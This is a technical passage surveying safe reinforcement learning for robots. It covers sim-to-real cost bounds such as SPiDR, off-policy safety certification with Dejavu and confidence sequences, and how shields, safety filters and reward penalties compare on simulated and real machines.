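Because of the reality gap, a policy that met its cost budget in simulation may exceed it on its first real run. Designers have two main ways to guard against this beforehand. They can train the policy pessimistically, so that it stays safe even if the simulator is somewhat wrong, or estimate its real cost from recordings of an older policy that already works safely.

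### Charging for disagreement between simulators

Domain randomization usually keeps the average cost across many simulators within the budget. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can fail even if every simulator is nearly perfect. Suppose an agent can choose action A or B, and each may lead to a state that earns a reward but also costs 1 at every later step. In all the simulators, A leads there with probability 0.51 and B with probability 0.50. The true probabilities are 0.52 and 0.51. If the budget allows a probability of 0.51, training selects A for its higher reward, and A exceeds the budget in reality. The excess is small, but a similar example exists for any size of error, because training pushes the policy's cost up to the budget.

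As and colleagues therefore derive a bound on the real cost of a policy:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL / (1 − γ) × average of D(s, a)

D(s, a) is the distance between the next states that a simulator predicts and those that actually follow, and L limits how fast the expected future cost can change between nearby states. The averages cover all the simulators and the states that the policy visits in them. This is related to the simulation lemma, but it accounts for the size of each prediction error, so an error of a millimetre in a robot's predicted position adds very little. If the error at each step changes the future cost by at most 0.001 and γ is 0.99, the extra term is at most 0.099.

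Nobody can calculate D without data from the real system. SPiDR replaces it with something that designers can measure in software, the disagreement among the simulators themselves:

1. Draw a batch of simulators with random settings and run the current policy in each.
2. At every step, give the same state and action to n further simulators and collect the next state from each.
3. Compute v(s, a), the variance of these next states, summed over all the numbers that describe a state.
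4. Record the cost as c + λv instead of c.
5. Update the policy with any algorithm for constrained MDPs.

The policy learns to avoid situations in which small changes to the physics lead to very different results. For a pole balanced on a cart, the simulators' results differ most when the pole is nearly upright and the cart pushes hard. The extra simulators add little to the training time. In three simulated tasks, eight of them were enough to keep the policy within its budget.

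As and colleagues prove that the trained policy meets its budget on the real system if the penalty λv is at least as large as the true gap term in every state. They also prove that disagreement among the simulators can provide a large enough penalty for a suitable λ, but only if the real system behaves much like the average of the simulators and the simulators always disagree at least a little. If no simulator models the battery, they may all agree on a braking distance that is too short, and the penalty is then small where it should be large.

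### The race car and the four-legged robot

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on two real machines. A remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving its arena, with a higher cost for faster collisions. A four-legged Unitree Go1 robot had to follow commands to walk and turn, with a cost of 1 at each step if any joint was in the outer quarter of its range. They trained every policy in simulation, then tested it in five trials on the car or ten on the Go1.

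Policies trained with plain domain randomization met the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both the car and the Go1, while SPiDR's policies met it on both machines. On the car, SPiDR's policies also earned more reward, because the others drove so fast that they often overshot the goal. On the Go1, both methods' policies lost about the same amount of reward when moved from simulation to hardware.

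Widening the range of simulators did not make domain randomization safe in a simulated version of the race car. As and colleagues tested policies in an environment with tyre forces that the training simulators left out. Domain randomization still broke the limit after they widened the range of one throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. SPiDR was the only method they tested that met the limit in this task, so disagreement among simulators over one setting can sometimes protect against a different kind of error.

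Setting a smaller cost budget in simulation is a simpler form of pessimism. As and colleagues found that this reduced the cost on the real car but did not bring it within the limit, even when they set the simulated budget to zero. The training algorithm failed to find a policy that met a budget of zero. A smaller budget also imposes the same extra caution in every state, even those the simulators predict well.

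### A danger outside the range

Suppose the delivery robot's simulators put the risk of a fall on the short route at between 0.001 and 0.009, while the true risk is 0.02. With a penalty of 200 for a fall, the worst of these simulators values the short route at

10 − 210 × 0.009 = 8.11

The long route is worth 8, so the robot takes the stairs even if it plans for the worst simulator, but the short route is really worth 5.8.

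SPiDR's penalty can cover risks outside the simulated range, but only if λ is large enough, and the simulators alone can't establish how large that is. Suppose the budget is 0.01 falls per trip and the state records only whether the robot has fallen, as 1 or 0. Suppose also that the short route has an average simulated risk of 0.005 but a real risk of 0.02. The variance of the simulated outcomes is also about 0.005, so with λ = 1 the route's penalized cost is just under 0.01. The robot may then take it on every trip and fall twice as often as the budget allows. With λ = 3, the penalized cost is about 0.02, so the robot can take the short route on only half its trips, which brings the real risk down to about 0.01.

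As and colleagues recommend starting with a λ that makes the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost, then lowering it step by step on the real system until the measured cost is close to the budget. Every policy in this process may be safe if the starting value is high enough, but the designers have to judge whether it is. The trials on the car and the Go1 therefore show that a suitable λ exists for these machines, but they are weaker evidence that designers can find one for a new machine before its first run.

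### Judging a new policy by an old one's trips

Tangri and Calliess's method, Dejavu, tests each policy instead of relying on how it was trained. It needs an older policy that already works safely on the real system. While that policy keeps running, Dejavu uses its recorded trajectories to estimate the new policy's cost.

The calculation is called importance weighting. Some recorded actions are more likely under the new policy than under the old one, so they should count for more. After step t of a trip, the weight is

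w_t = [new(a₀ | s₀) / old(a₀ | s₀)] × … × [new(a_t | s_t) / old(a_t | s_t)]

where new(a | s) and old(a | s) are the probabilities that the two policies give to action a in state s. The weighted cost of the trip is

w₀c₀ + γw₁c₁ + γ²w₂c₂ + …

The expected value of this sum over the old policy's trips equals the new policy's expected cost. The formula uses no simulated data, so a bad simulator cannot distort the estimate.

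Suppose the delivery robot's old policy takes the short route on 10% of trips, and the new one would take it on 25%. Each recorded short trip gets a weight of 0.25/0.10 = 2.5. In 10,000 recorded trips, the robot takes the short route about 1,000 times and falls on about 20 of them. The new policy's estimated fall rate is then 20 × 2.5 / 10,000 = 0.005 falls per trip. This matches the true rate of 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005, where 0.02 is the probability of a fall on a short trip.

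Dejavu cannot assess a policy that would take the short route if the old policy never takes it, because there are no short trips to weight. Long tasks are also difficult because the weights multiply at each step. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take the recorded action at each of ten steps, the weight reaches 1,024, and a single trip can dominate the estimate. Dejavu therefore trains each new policy to stay close to the old one and caps the weight, at about 2.7 in the experiments. The cap can only lower the estimated cost, which makes a policy look safer than it is.

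### A bound that engineers can check at any time

Even a correct method can underestimate a new policy's cost by chance, so Dejavu calculates an upper bound on that cost and deploys the policy only if the bound is within the budget. An ordinary 95% bound is valid only for a number of trips fixed in advance. If engineers check it after every batch and stop as soon as the policy passes, each check is another chance to approve an over-budget policy by luck.

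A confidence sequence avoids this problem. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) defines it as a series of intervals that, with probability at least 1 − α, contain the true value at every sample size at once. Dejavu builds its bound from an imaginary series of bets. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets before each trip that its weighted cost will be below the budget. Let Y be the weighted cost and m the budget, both divided by the largest weighted cost possible. After a bet of size b,

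new capital = old capital × [1 + b(m − Y)]

Dejavu approves the new policy when the gambler's capital reaches 1/α. If the policy's true cost is at or above the budget, these bets do not favour the gambler, so the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

For the delivery robot, the largest weighted cost is 2.5, so with a budget of 0.01, m is 0.004. If b is 0.5, each trip without a fall raises the capital by 0.2%, and each fall roughly halves it. At α = 0.05, the capital has to reach 20. This takes about 4,900 trips on average, with about 490 past the stairs and ten falls that the old policy would have had anyway.

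The number of trips needed for approval rises steeply as the new policy's cost approaches the budget. A policy that takes the short route on 40% of trips is also safe, with a cost of 0.008, but approving it takes about 56,000 trips even with the best constant bet. The coin-toss policy's cost equals the budget, so it could pass only by luck.

A poor simulator slows approval because more of the policies trained in it are unsafe or close to the limit, but it does not weaken the guarantee. *PERRY* (2025) handles scarce data differently, by calculating confidence intervals from real and synthetic data together.

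The designers must not use the test recordings to train or select the new policy. Otherwise they might choose a policy because it happened to look good on those trips, and the bound would no longer hold.

### One error allowance for unlimited updates

Dejavu builds on high-confidence policy improvement (HCPI), which Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh introduced in 2015. Like Dejavu, HCPI deploys a new policy only if a bound calculated from older data meets a threshold. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends requiring policies to pass this kind of evaluation before deployment, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies a similar test to language models.

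HCPI fixes the amount of data in advance, and its guarantee covers one test at a time. If each test has a 5% chance of approving an unsafe policy, the chance that 100 independent tests of unsafe policies would approve at least one is above 99%. A company that tests a new update for its robots every week would run that many tests in two years.

Dejavu divides a single allowance α among all the tests that will ever take place. In the simplest version, test number k, counting from zero, gets

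α / [(k + 1)(k + 2)]

The shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which never add up to more than 1, however many tests there are. A smaller share makes a test stricter, but the extra data needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/share. With α = 0.075, the tenth test gets an allowance of about 0.0007, which is 1/55 of the first test's, and needs about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good policy.

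Tangri and Calliess reduce this burden further by reusing both allowances and data. When a policy passes, Dejavu adds its allowance to that of the next test. This is valid because approving a safe policy is not an error and so uses up none of the allowance. If the approved policy was unsafe, the guarantee has already failed, and later tests cannot make it fail again. After a long run of approvals, the allowance for each test settles at about 0.65α instead of shrinking towards zero. When a policy fails, Dejavu keeps the recordings for the next candidate. This is valid only if it fixes the allowances for all the tests that might share those recordings before collecting them.

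The resulting theorem bounds the probability that Dejavu ever deploys a policy whose expected cost exceeds the budget. This probability is at most α plus the probability that the starting policy was unsafe. In the experiments, these were 0.075 and 0.025, for a total of 10%.

### Dejavu against three other methods

Tangri and Calliess compared the methods on three tasks, with 20 training runs for each. The "real" systems were also simulations, with physics that made the training simulator too optimistic:

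| Task | Each step costs 1 if | Cost limit | How the "real" version differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A two-legged robot runs | its speed exceeds 3.21 m/s | 5 | Stronger motors, a lighter body, less damping |
| A robot drives to goals | it is in a hazard or by a wall | 8 | Stronger motors, less damping, a delay of one step |
| An agent crosses a frozen lake | it is on an icy tile | 1.4 | Moves succeed 30–40% of the time instead of 50% |

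Constrained policy optimization (CPO) learned directly on the "real" system and earned the most reward, but it often used policies that exceeded the limit. HCPI stayed safe but barely improved on its starting policy. SPiDR and Dejavu also stayed safe, and Dejavu earned more reward.

The comparison with SPiDR is somewhat uneven. SPiDR used no "real" data for training, while Dejavu used about 9 million steps on each robot task and 800,000 on the lake. But Tangri and Calliess chose SPiDR's λ for each task by testing several values on the "real" system, and they did not count that data. In all three tasks, Dejavu used the same settings for staying close to the old policy and for capping the weights.

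The evidence for Dejavu's safety also comes more from measurement than from proof. The theorem assumes that the weights never reach the cap, but in the experiments they sometimes did. On average, the capped weights kept 80% of their proper total in the running task, 92% in the goal task and 98% on the lake. If 20% were missing at every step of a run, the test could underestimate the cost by as much as 20, four times the limit in the running task. Tangri and Calliess checked the approved policies separately, and the share of runs with an unsafe policy stayed within the promised 10%. But this check is rough because it used only 20 runs, and a method that failed 20% of the time would have about a one in five chance of failing in two or fewer of them.

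Dejavu's guarantee also requires the trips to be independent and the real system to stay the same. If the floor beside the stairs becomes wet after the robot has recorded its trips, the estimate still reflects the dry floor. Many machines also run continuously, without the fresh starts that would make their trips independent. Like any limit on expected cost, Dejavu's guarantee does not rule out a fall on an individual trip.

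### Starting cautiously on the real robot

A newly built robot may have no trusted policy to record, so it has to try something new. *SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) chooses what the robot tries first. It trains a large collection of policies in simulation, each for a different outcome, such as sliding a hockey puck to a particular spot on a table. For each outcome, it keeps the policy whose lowest safety score across several simulators is highest.

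On the real robot, a statistical model predicts the safety score of every policy in the collection. It starts from the simulated scores, and each real trial corrects its predictions for similar policies. The robot may try a policy only if

μ − κσ ≥ safety limit

where μ is the predicted score, σ is its uncertainty and κ sets the degree of caution. Among the permitted policies, it tries the one with the best prospect of improving the reward. In one simulated task, a spacecraft had to learn to hover 100 metres above an asteroid without going below 40 metres. It first hovered at about 200 metres, because the model was too uncertain about anything lower, and then worked its way down.

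Kaushik and colleagues also tested SafeAPT on a real Kuka robot arm that hits a puck towards a target 10 centimetres from a forbidden area. The robot had no violations in eight runs of 15 trials each. It averaged 4.4 violations per run when it relied on its simulated safety scores without correcting them, and 3.0 when it corrected the scores but had trained in only one simulator. Both the range of simulators and the real trials therefore contributed to its safety.

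If the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate, κ = 2 limits the chance of a violation to about 2.3% per trial. Over 15 independent trials at that level, the chance of at least one violation would be 29%. In a simulated task with a jointed arm, SafeAPT broke the limit about once in every three runs of 20 trials. A wrong prediction does little harm if it only misplaces a puck, but on a staircase the first one could destroy the robot.

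*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) describes a single policy that becomes less cautious as it gathers real data. One neural network uses the robot's recent experience to estimate what kind of environment it is in. Another predicts the full range of possible future costs for each action, not just the average. At first, the robot judges an action by the average of its worst outcomes. As the estimate of the environment improves, the robot takes more of the other outcomes into account.

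Suppose the delivery robot initially estimates the risk of the short route at 0.005 and has a budget of 0.01. The route's average cost is within budget. But if the robot considers only the worst tenth of outcomes, the average cost is 0.005/0.1 = 0.05, and it avoids the stairs. This protects it even though the true risk is four times the estimate. If it then detects that the building's floors are slippery, it can raise the estimate before it becomes less cautious.

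Without this extra caution, Han and Feng bound the expected cost by

d + L · ε(N)

where d is the budget, ε(N) is the error in the estimate of the environment after N real steps, and L limits how much that error can affect the cost. The policy is safe if its caution lowers the cost by at least L · ε(N). Their proof guarantees that a suitable level of caution exists only after some minimum number of real steps, so it does not cover the very start. It also assumes that the real environment lies within the range of the training simulators. The designers have to work out how much caution to use from simulations, because they cannot measure L or ε(N) on the real system in advance.

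Han and Feng tested their method on a navigation task and a driving task. All methods met the limits in training, apart from one that slightly exceeded the limit in the driving task. The tests then used 64 new simulated environments, some of them outside the training range:

| Method | Navigation: cost (limit 10) | Navigation: reward | Driving: cost (limit 20) | Driving: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
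| Domain randomization | 35.9 | 83 | 21.6 | 405 |
| SPiDR | 11.2 | 43 | 18.5 | 280 |
| Han and Feng | 8.9 | 50 | 16.8 | 365 |

The driving rewards varied widely between runs, so those differences are uncertain. When Han and Feng removed the early caution from their method in the navigation task, the cost started above the limit and fell as the robot gathered data. SPiDR slightly exceeded the limit in this task, although As and colleagues had found that it met the limit in their version of the task. SPiDR's safety depends on λ and on how much the new environment differs from the simulators.

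## How do the techniques compare on the same tasks?

Most experiments compare a shield with a reward penalty, or with an algorithm that tries to keep violations below a set limit. The shielded agents nearly always commit fewer violations, and they often earn more reward. But they usually start with information that the other agents can get only by committing violations, so it is hard to tell how much of the advantage comes from the shield itself.

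### A safety layer against a tuned penalty

Dalal and colleagues tested their safety layer, which corrects each action with a single formula, on four simulated tasks. In two, the agent moves a ball along a line or inside a cube and tries to keep it near a target that jumps to a new place every two seconds. In the other two, the agent fires a spaceship's engines to reach a fixed target in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. An episode ends if the ball leaves its region or the spaceship touches a wall.

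Dalal and colleagues first looked for a good penalty. The agent lost 1 point in the ball tasks, or 1,000 in the spaceship tasks, whenever it came too close to a boundary. These penalties were on the same scale as the reward for success. They tried six widths for the penalized strip, from 0.08 to 0.23 (the corridor is 1 unit wide), and trained ten agents for each width in each task. At every width, many episodes still ended in a violation. The best width differed between tasks, and wider strips were not consistently safer.

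They then compared agents that used the best width with agents that used the safety layer and agents that used neither. They ran a test episode after each training episode, and none of the 40 agents with the safety layer broke a limit in any test. Those agents also learned faster and earned the most reward.

The penalty helped in the ball tasks, though it did not stop the violations. In the spaceship tasks it made performance worse. Returns became strongly negative, and the agents never learned to reach the target. This may be because an untrained agent often enters the penalized strips along the corridor walls and rarely reaches the target. The strips are each 0.2 wide and together cover 40% of the corridor's width, and the penalty for one step inside them is as large as the reward for reaching the target.

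Dalal and colleagues' comparison is weaker evidence against penalties than it looks, because they varied the width of the strip but not the size of the penalty. Their count of violations also leaves out the 1,000 episodes of random actions per task that trained the safety layer, any of which could end in a violation. The agent had to vary its actions within each of these episodes, because when it repeated one random action throughout, the layer's network made more accurate predictions but gave worse protection.

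### Penalties in small worlds

Alshiekh and colleagues compared three agents in a 9-by-9 grid world, where a robot had to visit coloured regions in a set order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps. They trained one agent with an ordinary penalty for violations, one with a large penalty, and one with a shield that also penalized the actions it corrected. The shielded agent learned faster than the agent with the ordinary penalty, and both reached the highest reward. The agent with the large penalty learned no faster than the one with the ordinary penalty and did not reach the highest reward.

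They also trained a simulated car to drive clockwise round a block, with a penalty for hitting a wall. Without a shield, the car's reward rose during training, but it was still crashing at the end. With a shield and no extra penalty for corrected actions, the car never crashed and learned faster.

The same penalty can fail to prevent violations in one task and keep the agent from finishing another. In two 2026 experiments, the agent gained 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 1 point for a violation. In the first, by Pranger and Könighofer, the agent crossed slippery ground beside lava. Without a shield, it learned to reach the goal but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. The second, in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used a frozen lake with holes, where 5% of moves went in the wrong direction. The unshielded agent stayed near its starting point and never finished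 the task, while the shielded one learned to finish it.

The second agent probably stopped attempting the task because standing still brought more reward than attempting it badly. A heavy crash penalty can stop an agent from exploring a maze for the same reason.

These shields had accurate models. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* is a fairer test because its shield has to learn its model's probabilities during training. In the task with a safe road and a slippery one, the unshielded agent learned a policy that was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes, despite a strong penalty for violations. That policy's average reward, excluding penalties, was 9.57, compared with 5.12 for the safe policy learned with the shield.

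According to the paper, frequent rewards outweighed the penalty in the agent's estimates. Discounting may have contributed. If the slippery road is equally dangerous at each of its 100 steps, a 40.1% risk for the whole road means about 0.5% per step. With the paper's discount factor of 0.9, the expected penalty at the fork is then the same as for an immediate violation with a probability of about 5%. The shield calculated risk over 100 steps without discounting.

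### Drones that may take a small risk

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* includes two demonstrations with a simulated delivery drone. In the first, the drone must avoid buildings and a second drone. The shield's designers assumed that the second drone tries to cause a collision, so the guarantee holds however that drone flies. Every agent received a reward for delivering the package, a penalty for a violation and a small penalty for each step. Over five runs, the shielded agent had no collisions. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and received about as much reward, but it took many times longer.

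The second demonstration adds wind, which has a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course in each cell. The shields looked 20 steps ahead and blocked any action with a risk above 0, 0.03 or 0.05:

| Training | Route learned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | The shortest and narrowest gap between buildings | Most violations |
| Threshold 0.05 or 0.03 | Between the buildings, but slightly further from them | Fastest learning and highest reward |
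| Threshold 0 | All the way round the building | Fewest violations, but a lower final reward |

The unshielded agent could have taken the middle route, which earned more under a similar reward. This suggests that the penalty was large enough to make the narrow gap a poor choice, and that the agent failed to learn this. The shields helped by removing the riskiest routes from the search.

The shields that allowed some risk did best, but the comparison ranks agents by reward, which includes a collision penalty chosen by the designers. With a much larger penalty, agents that took the long way round could have come first, so the result doesn't show that a threshold of 0.03 is right for a real drone.

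### Filters against cost budgets

Oh and colleagues ran their comparison in Safety Gymnasium to test their theorem that a perfect filter costs no reward in the long run. A simulated car either drove to a goal past four pillars or circled as fast as possible inside a square wall. They tried two kinds of filter:

- The **rollout filter** is a version of Bastani's shield that simulates a learned backup policy for up to 100 steps.
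- The **value filter** skips the simulation and asks a neural network whether the car would still be safe.

The baselines were constrained policy optimization (CPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC), which has no cost limit. The filtered agents also learned with SAC. Oh and colleagues trained each method five times and compared violations after 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task.

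The rollout filter had no violations in any run. The value filter had some, because its network makes mistakes, but fewer than CPO or SAC. CPO had the most violations on the goal task and SAC the most on the circle task. On the goal task, both filtered agents and plain SAC reached about the same reward, and CPO matched them only after much longer training. On the circle task, the agent with the rollout filter learned fastest and earned the highest reward, even when CPO had extra training time. High speeds bring the car close to the wall in the circle task, so a filter prevents many crashes and restarts. A filter helps less in the goal task because the shortest path to the goal often misses the pillars anyway.

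The comparison favored the value filter in several ways. For SAC, a violation ended the episode and cut off later rewards but added no penalty, so the experiment does not show how a filter compares with a well-chosen penalty. CPO used networks with 64 neurons per layer, while the other methods used 256. Oh and colleagues also chose the filter's safety margin by trying several on the same tasks.

The larger problem is the filters' own training. Their backup policy took 2 million steps to train, 20 times as many as the comparison on the goal task covers, and the violation counts start only after that. Oh and colleagues point out that a filter can serve any number of tasks as long as the car's dynamics and the safety requirement stay the same. Spread over 20 such tasks, the extra training would add 100,000 steps to each, doubling the training steps per task instead of multiplying them by 21.

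### When the shield costs reward

A less permissive shield can perform worse. In *A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Dawood, Shokry and Bennewitz (2024) trained a simulated wheeled robot to drive to a series of goals among randomly placed obstacles. They compared five methods in three environments, with a million training steps and three random seeds for each. The hardest environment had eight pillars and eight L-shaped walls, in which a robot can easily get stuck.

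Plain SAC reached the most goals but had many collisions. Two versions of SAC with a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable penalty, had fewer collisions and reached fewer goals. A fixed shield, tuned by hand in advance, prevented every collision in all three environments, but its robot reached the fewest goals in the two harder ones.

Dawood and colleagues' own shield uses a second learning agent to adjust how strongly the shield avoids each obstacle. The robot using it had almost no collisions, while some other methods had up to 200, and it reached more goals than the robot with the fixed shield. It also came first on their main measure, goals reached per collision. That measure counts zero collisions as one, so a robot that reaches 1,000 goals with one collision scores twice as high as a robot that reaches 500 with none. This is reasonable for robots that can survive a bump, but the fixed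 shield is better if no collision is acceptable.

A shield can also slow learning, as *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* found in a comparison with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. The shielded version stayed within its safety limit throughout, but it learned slightly more slowly on most tasks and much more slowly on two bridge-crossing tasks. The unshielded agent learned almost immediately to go straight through the danger, while the shielded agent had to find the bridge or a way round, so their learning times are for different routes. CPO and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier both learned to respect the limit, but neither earned a high reward on every task.

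### How fair are the comparisons?

Suppose the delivery robot's designers set a penalty of 200 for a fall. The table shows the expected number of falls in 1,000 trips if they are right about the 2% risk on the short route, and if they wrongly believe it is 0.5%:

| Method | Risk estimated correctly | Risk estimated at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Shield with a threshold of 0.01 | 0 | 20 |
| Policy trained in a simulator, no further learning | 0 | 20 |
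| Penalty, learning only from real trips | About 10 | About 10 |

In the second column, the shielded robot takes the short route every time because the shield permits it and the robot has not yet learned from its falls. If it learns from the same penalty, it too will stop taking that route after about 10 falls. The third robot falls about 10 times in both columns because it does not use the estimate.

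An experiment that gives the shield a correct model tests only the case in the first column. Alshiekh and colleagues gave their grid-world shields a precise model, and the predictions of Oh and colleagues' rollout filter were reliable because the car it protected was simulated. In that case, the shield's advantage over the penalty comes entirely from information about the risk. Designers who have that information could also use it to penalize entering the corridor, and the robot would then learn to avoid the stairs without falling.

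*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) makes the comparison fairer by giving some of the competing agents the same estimates of unknown environment features that its shield uses. These agents receive the estimates as part of their observations, but they still have to learn what the estimates imply for safety.

Nearly all the experiments also keep the shield on during testing. This suits a robot that will always have a shield, but it makes it hard to tell what the agent itself has learned.

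The results also come mostly from simulators. Krasowski and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on provably safe reinforcement learning and marked only a handful as including physical experiments. Dawood and colleagues ran their trained policies on a real wheeled robot, but only to show how their shield adjusts itself, not to compare it with other methods. A simulated test of a shield cannot reveal a danger that is missing from both the shield's model and the simulator.

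Few comparisons include simulation pretraining. Dawood and colleagues chose only baselines that learn from scratch, so that none would have a head start. In most other papers, the simulator stands in for the real world, and accidents in it count as real ones. Some studies, such as the whiteboard-wiping experiments with SLAC and the Dejavu benchmarks, do compare ways of using a simulator, but none includes a shield that checks each action against a safe set.

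No published study appears to compare all three techniques on the same task. A fair comparison would need a real machine, or a second simulator that none of the methods had seen. It would give every method the same information about the dangers and count every accident from the start, including those that happen while collecting data for a shield or calibrating a simulator. Until then, any overall ranking has to combine experiments with different tasks, budgets and definitions of a violation.

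### The techniques side by side

Most of the work in shielding goes into building the shield. Krasowski and colleagues note that provably safe methods require expertise in verification. Running a shield can take little time. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, it took less than 15% of the training time, even with unoptimized code. A penalty takes minutes to add, but finding the right one may take many training runs. Someone has to build and calibrate a simulator, and update it when the real system changes.

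| | Shield | Reward shaping | Simulation pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge needed** | A safety specification and a model of what can happen, with probabilities if some risk is allowed | A penalty that reflects the rewards and risks of the task | A simulator that includes the task and its dangers |
| **What is guaranteed** | No violations, or a limited risk, during training and use | With a penalty, that the best policy is safe; with potential-based shaping, only that the best policy stays the same | No real accidents during simulated training; nothing about the real system without a further method |
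| **When it holds** | The model and sensors are right, the agent starts in the safe set, and the shield stays on | The penalty is large enough, safe and unsafe actions differ clearly in risk, and the agent learns a nearly optimal policy | Training stays in software; bounds on real costs need extra assumptions or real data |
| **Typical failure** | The shield permits a danger missing from its model, or blocks too much | The agent accepts the penalty as a price worth paying, or stops attempting the task | The policy depends on something the simulator gets wrong |
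| **How the failure shows itself** | A violation after an action that the shield approved; or low reward and constant interventions | Violations continue after the reward has levelled off; or the agent hardly moves | Good results in simulation, followed by violations on the first real runs |
| **Engineering cost** | High at the start, for the model and the verification; often low while running | Low at the start, but repeated tuning | High for building and calibrating the simulator, with more work whenever the real system changes |

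## What is gained by combining them?

A robot can use a shield, a penalty and simulated training together, so that each compensates for a weakness in another. A penalty can discourage the agent from proposing actions that the shield would block, and designers can train the shield itself in a simulator without causing harm. Such combinations have reduced violations in experiments, but they add less safety when the methods share a mistake.

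### Penalizing the size of a correction

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, taught drones to fly with a safety filter that makes the smallest change to a command that still leaves the drone a safe plan. An agent that has never trained with such a filter may keep pushing against it, which makes the flight jerky. They changed training in three ways:

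- The filter corrects the agent's commands during training as well as afterwards.
- The agent loses reward for each correction.
- Every episode starts in a state from which the filter can find a safe plan.

With the correction penalty, the agent receives

r − α‖u − u′‖²

where u is the agent's command, u′ is the corrected one and α sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the delivery robot heads for the stairs at 1 metre per second and the filter allows only 0.6. With α = 1, the robot loses 0.4² = 0.16. If it had chosen 0.7, it would have lost only 0.01. A constant penalty, like the one Krasowski and colleagues used, charges the same for both, so it doesn't show the agent that 0.7 was nearly right.

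In theory, a penalty can be much smaller when combined with a filter. Without a filter, the delivery robot needed a penalty above 90 to stay off the stairs. If a filter always sends it down the long route, choosing the short route no longer earns more, so any penalty above zero is enough to make it choose the long one. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues make the same argument in general terms, but warn that a trained policy may still propose unsafe actions.

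In their main simulated task, a drone had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure, so following the path exactly would break the limits. They tried every combination of the three changes, with five training runs each, and all three together gave the highest return. The table compares agents trained with all three changes to agents trained with none. The maximum return is 250:

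| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Rate of change of commands, with filter | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No changes, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| No changes, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210 | 222 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| All three, α = 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
| All three, α = 1 | 214 | 31 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| All three, α = 10 | 211 | 211 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
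| All three, α = 100 | 202 | 202 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

With a small α, the agent can hardly fly the course without the filter. At α = 10, it flies equally well with or without the filter. It still needs the filter for safety, because every agent broke the limits when flying without one.

The combination had little effect on the final return, since the difference between 214 and 210 is well within the variation between flights. It mainly reduced violations during training and sped up learning. At α = 10, the agent reached 80% of its final return seven times sooner than the fastest agent trained without the changes, although each training step took about five times as long to compute.

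The filter was less reliable in the simulation that prepared agents for a real drone. Its model's largest prediction error was 0.127, but Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues treated the largest errors as outliers and set the filter to allow for only 0.052. Violations rose to 11.9% of training steps at α = 0.1, 6.3% at α = 1 and 2.7% at α = 10, whereas α had made no difference to violations in the earlier task. A stronger penalty may therefore compensate for a slightly inaccurate filter by keeping the drone away from its limits, but this conclusion is tentative because the results varied widely between runs. On the real drone, the best combination earned a return of 316 out of 375, compared with 312 for an ordinary violation penalty and 264 for no penalty.

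### Carrying a shield from the simulator to real rooms

The drone's filter needed a model of how the drone moves. Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, instead trained a shield from camera images, for a robot that must cross a room without hitting the furniture. Their method has three stages:

1. **Sim.** The robot practises in many randomly furnished rooms. It learns one policy for the task, a backup policy for avoiding obstacles, and a safety critic that predicts how close the robot will come to an obstacle if the backup policy takes over after the next action.
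2. **Lab.** The robot trains in rooms that resemble its future workplace, with the shield always on. If the critic predicts that an action will bring the robot too close to an obstacle, the backup policy acts instead.
3. **Real.** The robot works in similar rooms that it has never seen.

Early in the Sim stage, the backup policy chooses every action and the shield is off, because the critic hasn't learned enough to be useful. Control passes gradually to the task policy while the shield comes on. The critic learns distances instead of a yes-or-no record of collisions, so it also learns from near misses.

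The task policy can behave in many ways, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, and a random code selects one for each episode. Lab training leaves the neural networks unchanged and adjusts only how often each code comes up. This makes it possible to calculate a lower bound on the robot's success in new rooms, where success means reaching the goal without a collision. With probability at least 1 − δ,

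success in new rooms ≥ success in Lab rooms − √{ [KL + ln(2√N / δ)] / (2N) }

Here N is the number of Lab rooms, and KL measures how far Lab training has shifted the distribution of codes. With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 6.6 percentage points below the Lab result if KL is 0, and 9.7 points below if KL is 10. With 100 rooms, the gap is at least 19.5 points. Few designers can furnish hundreds of real rooms, so Hsu and colleagues used simulated ones for the Lab stage too.

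Across five kinds of Lab, their method had 4% to 77% fewer violations in training than earlier safe-learning methods, and 26% to 54% fewer in later tests. In the most realistic Lab, adding the shield raised the guaranteed success rate from 36.6% to 78.6% and the guaranteed safety rate from 36.7% to 79.4%. The paper also gives 78.6% as an average success rate in tests, so the guaranteed success rate may be somewhat lower. A safety guarantee of 79.4% still allows a collision on about one trip in five. The backup policy was unreliable in tight spaces. In one run it steered the robot round an obstacle and away from the goal, towards a wall that the robot then failed to avoid.

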